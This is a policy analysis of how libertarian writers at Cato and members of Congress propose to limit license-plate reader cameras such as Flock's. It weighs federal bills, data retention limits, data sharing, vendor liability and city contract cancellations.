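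Peikoff treats Flock as the government's agent when it records cars and as a private owner when someone attacks its cameras. These positions are compatible. A builder working on a city hall is doing public work but still owns his truck, and nobody may smash it even if the city hall is a bad idea.

Other libertarians are less strict. Cavedon does not recommend what he calls "vigilante actions," but his stated reason is that they are likely to cause a backlash. O'Keeffe describes masked people with electric saws as part of a genuine grassroots movement and does not criticize them. J.D. Tuccille wrote in Reason that direct action is sometimes the only way to make politicians consider civil liberties. Tuccille's argument might explain why sabotage works, but it doesn't answer Peikoff's objection, especially in cities where residents can still persuade the council to cancel the contract.

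Customers cannot always end a Flock contract when they want to. Reason reported in October that Elgin Community College in Illinois had tried to cancel its contract and that Flock had refused. The college tied garbage bags over the cameras, and Flock's technicians cut them down.

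## Which limits Cato's writers favor and which they reject

Mike Fox recommends canceling contracts in his August post, which sets out the most detailed program from a Cato writer. He also wants Congress to keep federal agencies and federal money away from plate readers, and to let drivers sue the companies that make them. He wants courts to stop excusing police who act on alerts they haven't verified. He doesn't discuss how long cities should keep readings or whom they may share them with, and he mentions audit logs only to dismiss them.

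Matthew Cavedon's priority is to limit police searches of what the cameras record, whereas Fox mostly wants fewer cameras. Cavedon's best-case system combines warrants, a 30-day limit on keeping most records and independent control over access.

As of early December 2026, none of the federal bills had become law. Any that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on January 3 will lapse. In October, *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced* (Smalley, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether leaders would make time for votes after the election. President Trump, who could veto a bill, has backed the cameras. But the sponsors come from both parties, and Reason's *A new bill reflects the bipartisan backlash against Flock-enabled mass surveillance* (2026) cites surveys showing resistance across the political spectrum.

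| Measure | What it would do | Cato's writers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burchett's bill (H.R. 9800) | Bar federal agencies from buying or using plate readers | Fox backs it | Introduced July 21 |
| Massie's Flock-Off Act (H.R. 10221) | Stop federal money from paying for them | Fox backs a stronger version | Introduced September 3 |
| Luna's ban | Outlaw Flock cameras | Fox welcomes it | Not introduced by August 20 |
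| Right to sue vendors | Make companies pay for surveillance errors | Fox proposes it | A proposal |
| No good-faith defense for unverified alerts | Expose officers and cities to more liability | Fox proposes it | Mainly up to the courts |
| City cancellations | Take down a city's own cameras | Fox urges them; Cavedon leaves it to each community | More than 130 cities by September 23 |
| Self's PRIVACY Act (H.R. 9716) | Make federal agents get a warrant for local data | Fox's post omits it | Introduced July 15 |
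| Retention limits | Delete old readings | Fox's post omits them; Cavedon would include 30 days | Vary by state |

### Federal agencies and federal money

The Protection Against Mass Surveillance Act, sponsored by Rep. Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, would stop federal agencies from buying, operating or accessing plate readers, and stop state and local governments from spending federal money on them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Your car is being tracked without a warrant* (2026). Burchett says of the cameras, "We gotta ban these dadgum things," but under his bill a police department could keep cameras it pays for from its own budget.

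In other ways the bill is very broad. WIVK, a Knoxville radio station, reports in *Burchett Introduces Bill to Ban Federal Use of Flock Cameras* (2026) that it covers facial recognition and technologies that identify people by fingerprint, iris, voice or gait. As described, the bill could stop the FBI from matching fingerprints unless it contains an exception.

Accounts of the bill also differ on what evidence it would keep out of court. WIVK reports that courts could not admit information collected through the prohibited systems. The Examiner reports that the ban covers only data that a federal agency obtains. If WIVK is right, a county prosecutor might be unable to use plate-reader evidence too, and the bill would matter a great deal to local police.

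In July, Rep. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, first promised a tougher measure that would withhold federal money from cities and police departments that deploy Flock and similar cameras, according to WDRB, a Louisville television station. Fox describes this version, which would deny cities with plate readers grants from the Department of Homeland Security, the Justice Department and highway safety programs.

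The bill that Massie wrote is weaker. The draft text that his office posted, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Flock-Off Act* (2026), bars anyone from spending federal money on the cameras. A city that has already spent federal money on them must shut those cameras off within 180 days to keep receiving money from the same program. The bill does not penalize a city that pays for its own cameras, although Massie's statement in the Office of Rep. Eric Burlison's *Reps. Massie, Burlison Introduce Legislation to Defund Surveillance State Cameras* (2026) says it withholds money from cities that deploy Flock.

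Massie's draft defines the cameras by their function, so it covers Axon's and Motorola's as well as Flock's. It applies to devices that automatically read a vehicle's features and send the result to a remote system for storage, analysis or sharing. A plate reader that checked plates against a list stored in the patrol car and sent nothing elsewhere would apparently fall outside the definition, so federal money could still pay for the simplest live alerts.

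The draft also makes exceptions for toll collection and for border-security cameras within a mile of the Canadian or Mexican border. Federal money could therefore keep funding cameras in Nogales, the border town in the title of Best's essay for Cato.

Two other proposals are closer to the condition on grants that Fox prefers than the bill Massie eventually filed is. In May Reps. Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Chuy García, an Illinois Democrat, offered an amendment to the highway bill, and EPIC and other groups urged Congress to adopt it. *Legislation Killed Would Have Effectively Blocked Police LPR, Including Flock*, an article in the video surveillance trade publication IPVM, says the amendment would have used federal spending power to end police plate reading nationwide. It failed in committee on May 21. The Ban Flock Act, from Bernie Sanders and his allies on the left, would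 deny federal funding to states that deploy the cameras, according to Smalley.

Rep. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, said in July that she was drafting an outright ban on Flock cameras. The Washington Times (2026) reported on August 20 that her office had not said when she would introduce it. If the ban named only Flock, cities could replace its cameras with a competitor's.

### Warrants for federal agents

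Rep. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, would leave local cameras running but restrict federal access to them. *Congressman Keith Self Introduces the PRIVACY Act* (2026), published by his office, says federal law enforcement would need a warrant to access or query data from state and local surveillance systems. Agents could keep the data for 30 days, or longer if it was evidence in a prosecution or a court granted an extension.

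This addresses Michael Soyfer's worry that federal agents would ask local police to run searches for them. But local police could still search their own database without a warrant, and the bill doesn't limit how long they keep readings. According to BillTrack50 (2026), which tracks legislation, the attorney general would draw up the list of covered technologies. That would let the official who oversees the FBI decide what the bill covers, although the bill names plate readers as an example.

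In April, Massie and Rep. Lauren Boebert, a Colorado Republican, introduced a much stronger bill, the Surveillance Accountability Act. The Washington Times says it would require both federal and local agencies to get a warrant based on probable cause. The Office of Rep. Thomas Massie's *Reps. Massie and Boebert Introduce the "Surveillance Accountability Act"* says it would also let people sue for damages when government employees violate their Fourth Amendment rights.

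Fox's post praises Massie's plan for grants but doesn't mention this bill, which is closer to the Fourth Amendment than anything on his list. The bill also resembles the warrant rule Cavedon wants, though it may go further. Biometric Update describes a provision that covers license-plate images and movement patterns when a driver has not consented. If police needed a warrant just to keep a plate image, they could not run an ordinary plate-reader network, because no judge could find probable cause for every passing car.

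### How long to keep a reading

States set very different limits on how long police can keep plate readings. According to Crump (2026) in *Of course Flock cameras are being attacked*, New Hampshire requires police to delete most readings after three minutes and Utah after nine months. Virginia allows 21 days. Many departments keep readings for 30 days. Josh Hawley's bill would allow ten, and some advocates, including Peikoff of the Pacific Legal Foundation, want police to delete most readings within a day.

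At 5,500 scans a day, an average Flock camera would have about 11 scans in storage at any moment under New Hampshire's rule, 38,500 under Flock's seven-day default, 165,000 under a 30-day limit and about 1.5 million under Utah's rule. New Hampshire's rule still allows alerts but effectively rules out searches of past scans.

Crump, a law professor at Berkeley, doesn't oppose plate readers but objects to storing so many records about people police don't suspect. She cites a 2020 state audit of the Los Angeles police, which found that 99.9 percent of the department's 320 million stored images showed vehicles that weren't on a hot list.

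California lawmakers have considered a bill, SB 1013, that would require a warrant to search most data older than 75 days but would not require anyone to delete it. The warrant rule would never apply in a city that deletes its readings after 30 days. Schlott says the bill would also require officer training, annual audits and logs of every search. Those requirements would affect every department.

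Connecticut is one of the states that only recently began to limit plate readers. Reason reported on October 26 that the state had previously imposed no limits at all, and took the new restrictions as evidence of how few meaningful protections drivers have.

Even a strict state law works only if police follow it, and the Institute for Justice says that agencies across Virginia are not complying with the state's plate-reader law. A shorter retention limit also doesn't erase plate readings that an officer exported before the deadline.

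### Sharing, and what Flock has promised

If a city shares its readings freely, its own rules protect drivers only until another agency gets the data. The ACLU's *Automatic License Plate Reader Privacy Model Bill* (2026) would let an agency share plate data only with a government body that agrees not to pass it on, or with someone who has a warrant for the specific data. It would also forbid giving outsiders direct access to the system. Cavedon gives the example of an Illinois agency whose readings reach immigration agents through an Indiana agency. Under the bill, the Indiana agency would have to promise not to pass the readings on unless the law required it. Even so, the ACLU's Chad Marlow told Smalley that only a ban would fully protect people.

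Smalley reports that Hawley's Stop Flock Abuse Act would stop companies and local governments from selling or giving plate data to anyone outside government. That would keep the data from data brokers, but it would not stop a police department from helping a federal agency. The bill would also require officers to get written approval before a search, require supervisors to carry out routine audits, and bar companies from adding facial recognition to the cameras.

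One of the protections in Hawley's bill would shield driver data from public-records requests. That makes sense for photographs of a neighbor's car, but reporters and stalking victims exposed many abuses by reading search logs that governments had released. If a court treated the plate numbers in those logs as driver data, the bill would make abuse by officers harder to detect.

Flock's August reforms are weaker than Hawley's rules because Flock only recommends the seven-day limit. Smalley wrote in October that Flock still let departments keep data for 30 days in many cases. Robert Frommer called the reforms window dressing. He also objected that police would audit themselves, and said the staff assigned to audits in Norfolk were overstretched.

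Still, the default matters, because busy departments often leave settings unchanged. In those places, the records of most drivers' travel would cover three weeks less. Soyfer's objection is harder for Flock to answer, because the reforms contain no warrant requirement and a company cannot create one that binds the police.

### One car, ten days after a robbery

Suppose a gray sedan passes a camera near a shop just after a robbery. Its plate isn't on a hot list, so no alert goes out. Ten days later, a witness gives police the plate number, and a detective searches for the car. Assume cameras around the city photograph it about 3.8 times a day, as they did for one of the Norfolk plaintiffs. If the records are kept for 30 days and police don't need a warrant to search them, the detective would see about 115 sightings, including the one near the shop.

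| Rule | The sighting near the shop | The driver's other travels |
|---|---|---|
| Delete after three minutes | Gone | None |
| Delete after seven days | Gone | About 27 sightings, all since the robbery |
| Keep 30 days, but require a warrant | Available if a judge approves | Only what the warrant covers |
| Burchett's bill, with local police and local money | Available without a warrant | About 114 sightings |

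The seven-day rule erases the one sighting that bears on the robbery but keeps a week of records of the driver's later errands. If the detective had searched during the first week and exported the record, police would still have the evidence. Under Hawley's ten-day limit, the sighting would be about to be deleted, so a delay of a few hours could keep police from finding it.

New Hampshire's rule protects the driver the most and hinders police the most. Police could still put the plate on a hot list and find the sedan the next time it passed a camera, but they could not show that it had been near the shop.

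A judge could limit a warrant to the hour around the robbery, so police could still get the useful sighting while most of the driver's history stayed private. This is easy because the witness remembered the plate number. If the witness remembered only a gray sedan, police would need a much broader warrant, which they might not get.

Neither Burchett's bill nor Massie's draft would help this driver, because the police are local, the city pays for the cameras, and no federal agency is involved. Fox praises both, but for the most common kind of search they protect drivers less than a simple deletion rule would.

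### Suing the company

Fox wants Congress to let victims of "automated surveillance errors" sue vendors in federal court for damages, in addition to any case they have against the police. Victims can already try to sue a vendor, as Chrisanna Elser has done in Colorado, but a federal statute would make clear that they have a claim. The Ban Flock Act would let people sue the federal government, and the Surveillance Accountability Act would let them sue government employees, but neither bill would create a right to sue vendors.

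Who would have a clear case depends largely on what counts as an error by the vendor. Brandon Upchurch, whose plate a camera misread in Toledo, would have one. Of the three victims Fox names, only Angela Lipps would, and her case involved facial recognition rather than plate readers.

Joel Feder's case would be a test because Flock designed its software to match partial plate numbers. A jury might call that a design defect, or it might blame the incomplete entry in the FBI's database and the officers who didn't compare the plates. Fox doesn't say how a court should divide the blame, or whether a victim would have to prove that the vendor was careless.

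Liability would probably make Flock more cautious. If it had to pay for false alerts but not for stolen cars it missed, it would withhold more of its uncertain readings, and police would lose some genuine hits. It might also hold each alert until someone had compared the photograph with the listed plate, which would cost little and catch most misreads. Less helpfully, it could write contracts that make cities repay whatever it loses in court.

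These lawsuits probably would not end the service. Of the mistaken stops over eight years that the Institute for Justice found in its July survey, machine error caused roughly nine. If each of those drivers had won $1 million, the awards would have totaled about $9 million. At about $3,000 per camera, 120,000 cameras bring in around $360 million a year. The survey misses many stops, but the true number would have to be hundreds of times higher for such awards to take up most of that income.

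If Congress instead let drivers sue over every recording, damages of even one dollar per scan would bankrupt the company at once, because it makes 20 billion scans a month. Fox's proposal covers only errors, so it would make plate readers safer for people like Upchurch but do little about his larger complaint, that the cameras record everyone.

### Police who trust an alert

Fox also argues that relying on an unverified alert "should not qualify as objective good faith under the Fourth Amendment." Good faith matters most when a defendant asks a judge to exclude evidence from an unlawful search, because judges often let prosecutors use it if the officers reasonably believed they were acting lawfully.

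Fox has to address the precedent set by *Herring v. United States* (2009). Police in Alabama arrested Bennie Dean Herring on a warrant that a neighboring county had withdrawn months earlier but left in its computer, and they found drugs and a gun. The Supreme Court allowed the evidence because the mistake was isolated negligence, but added that officers might be reckless to rely on a system with widespread errors.

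That exception suits Fox's argument. He says documented failure rates put police departments "on notice," and he links to a report on Roseville's misreads. A department that knew most of its alerts were wrong and still let officers act on them alone could hardly call the next wrong stop an isolated mistake, though one that knew only of Flock's published accuracy figures would have a better defense.

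But excluding evidence does nothing for most of the people Fox wants to help. Upchurch and Feder had committed no crime, so there was no evidence to exclude. They need a civil suit, where an individual officer can claim qualified immunity, the doctrine Cavedon wants to end. A city cannot claim that immunity, but a victim must show that the city's policy or custom caused the violation.

Such suits can already succeed. In 2009 San Francisco police held Denise Green at gunpoint because of a misread plate. A trial judge ruled for the officers, but in 2014 the Ninth Circuit sent the case back because a jury could find that they should have checked the plate before stopping her.

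Fox's rule would extend that principle and give every department a reason to verify alerts, as Roseville does. It has clear advantages over his other proposals because it costs little and applies to any vendor's cameras. It would have to define verification as checking both the list entry and the photograph.

### Canceling Flock, or canceling plate readers

Fox urges cities to follow Chandler, Arizona, in discontinuing "Flock-style contracts," a phrase that also covers Flock's competitors. Smalley reported, however, that in recent weeks some police departments had ended their Flock contracts and signed with another plate-reader company. Los Angeles stopped working with Flock in July over privacy concerns, but it had already put Axon's plate readers in its patrol cars.

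Switching vendors can still help if the new system keeps less data or shares it with fewer agencies. But a council that objects to the recording itself would need to ban plate readers, and one that objects to the searches could write rules that apply to any vendor it hires.

Cancellation also doesn't remove cameras that a city doesn't control. Officials in St. Lucie County, Florida, discovered 14 Flock cameras they had not known about or issued permits for. Shops and homeowners' associations may keep theirs, and residents still drive through neighboring towns. Chandler's residents benefited when Tempe, next door, turned off its cameras two weeks after Fox's post. Neighboring cities that cancel together can protect their residents much better than one city alone.

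Local decisions do come faster. Many cities acted while Congress was still introducing bills. In November, Reason described growing ballot-box resistance to the cameras, with voters of different political views demanding more say over how officials monitor them.

### Federal pressure and local choice

Burchett's limit on federal agencies and Massie's draft both fit the usual libertarian preference for making decisions close to the people they affect, although Fox's support for federal intervention in local policing seems odd at first. Under Burchett's limit, Congress would restrain only the federal government. Under Massie's draft, a town could still buy plate readers, but taxpayers elsewhere wouldn't help pay for them. If anything, ending that subsidy would make the decision more local.

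The broader grant condition in Fox's post is harder to reconcile with local control. Under it, a town that bought cameras with its own tax money could lose unrelated highway safety money. The Supreme Court allows Congress to attach some conditions to grants. In 1987, it upheld a law that withheld some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. But even a lawful condition can pressure a town to abandon something its voters want, which would conflict with Cavedon's preference for local choice. Luna's ban would override local choice entirely.

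Fox justifies this by saying that local databases "inevitably merge into a national monitoring matrix." That is a good reason for Congress to regulate the merging. A federal law could require agencies to get a warrant before sharing plate readings across state lines, while leaving each town free to run its own cameras. This would address the spillover Fox describes and respect local choice better than a condition on grants, but his post doesn't consider it.

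States could also set some of the limits. A state law can protect drivers throughout the state, though not beyond it, and lawmakers can compare New Hampshire's results with Utah's. Fox says states should also discontinue the contracts, but he regards federal legislation as "essential" to make sure someone is accountable everywhere.

### Statutes or the Fourth Amendment

Fox hopes the Fourth Amendment itself will bring Flock down, which fits only partly with his call for all these laws. But people often need a statute to enforce a constitutional right. For example, they sue local police for violating the Constitution mainly under a law Congress passed in 1871. A law that required warrants, or stopped officers from using unverified alerts as an excuse, could also be a way to enforce the amendment.

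His other proposals go beyond the Fourth Amendment, which doesn't prohibit a company from selling a product that sometimes misreads a plate, or Congress from paying for one. A driver may have a constitutional claim against Flock if it acts as the government's agent, but a right to damages for faulty software would be closer to product liability.

Fox has a reason to prefer a constitutional ruling if he can get one. Congress can weaken a statute at any time, and it can write exceptions into a bill before it becomes law, as the House did in 2024 when it exempted plate-reader data from the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act.
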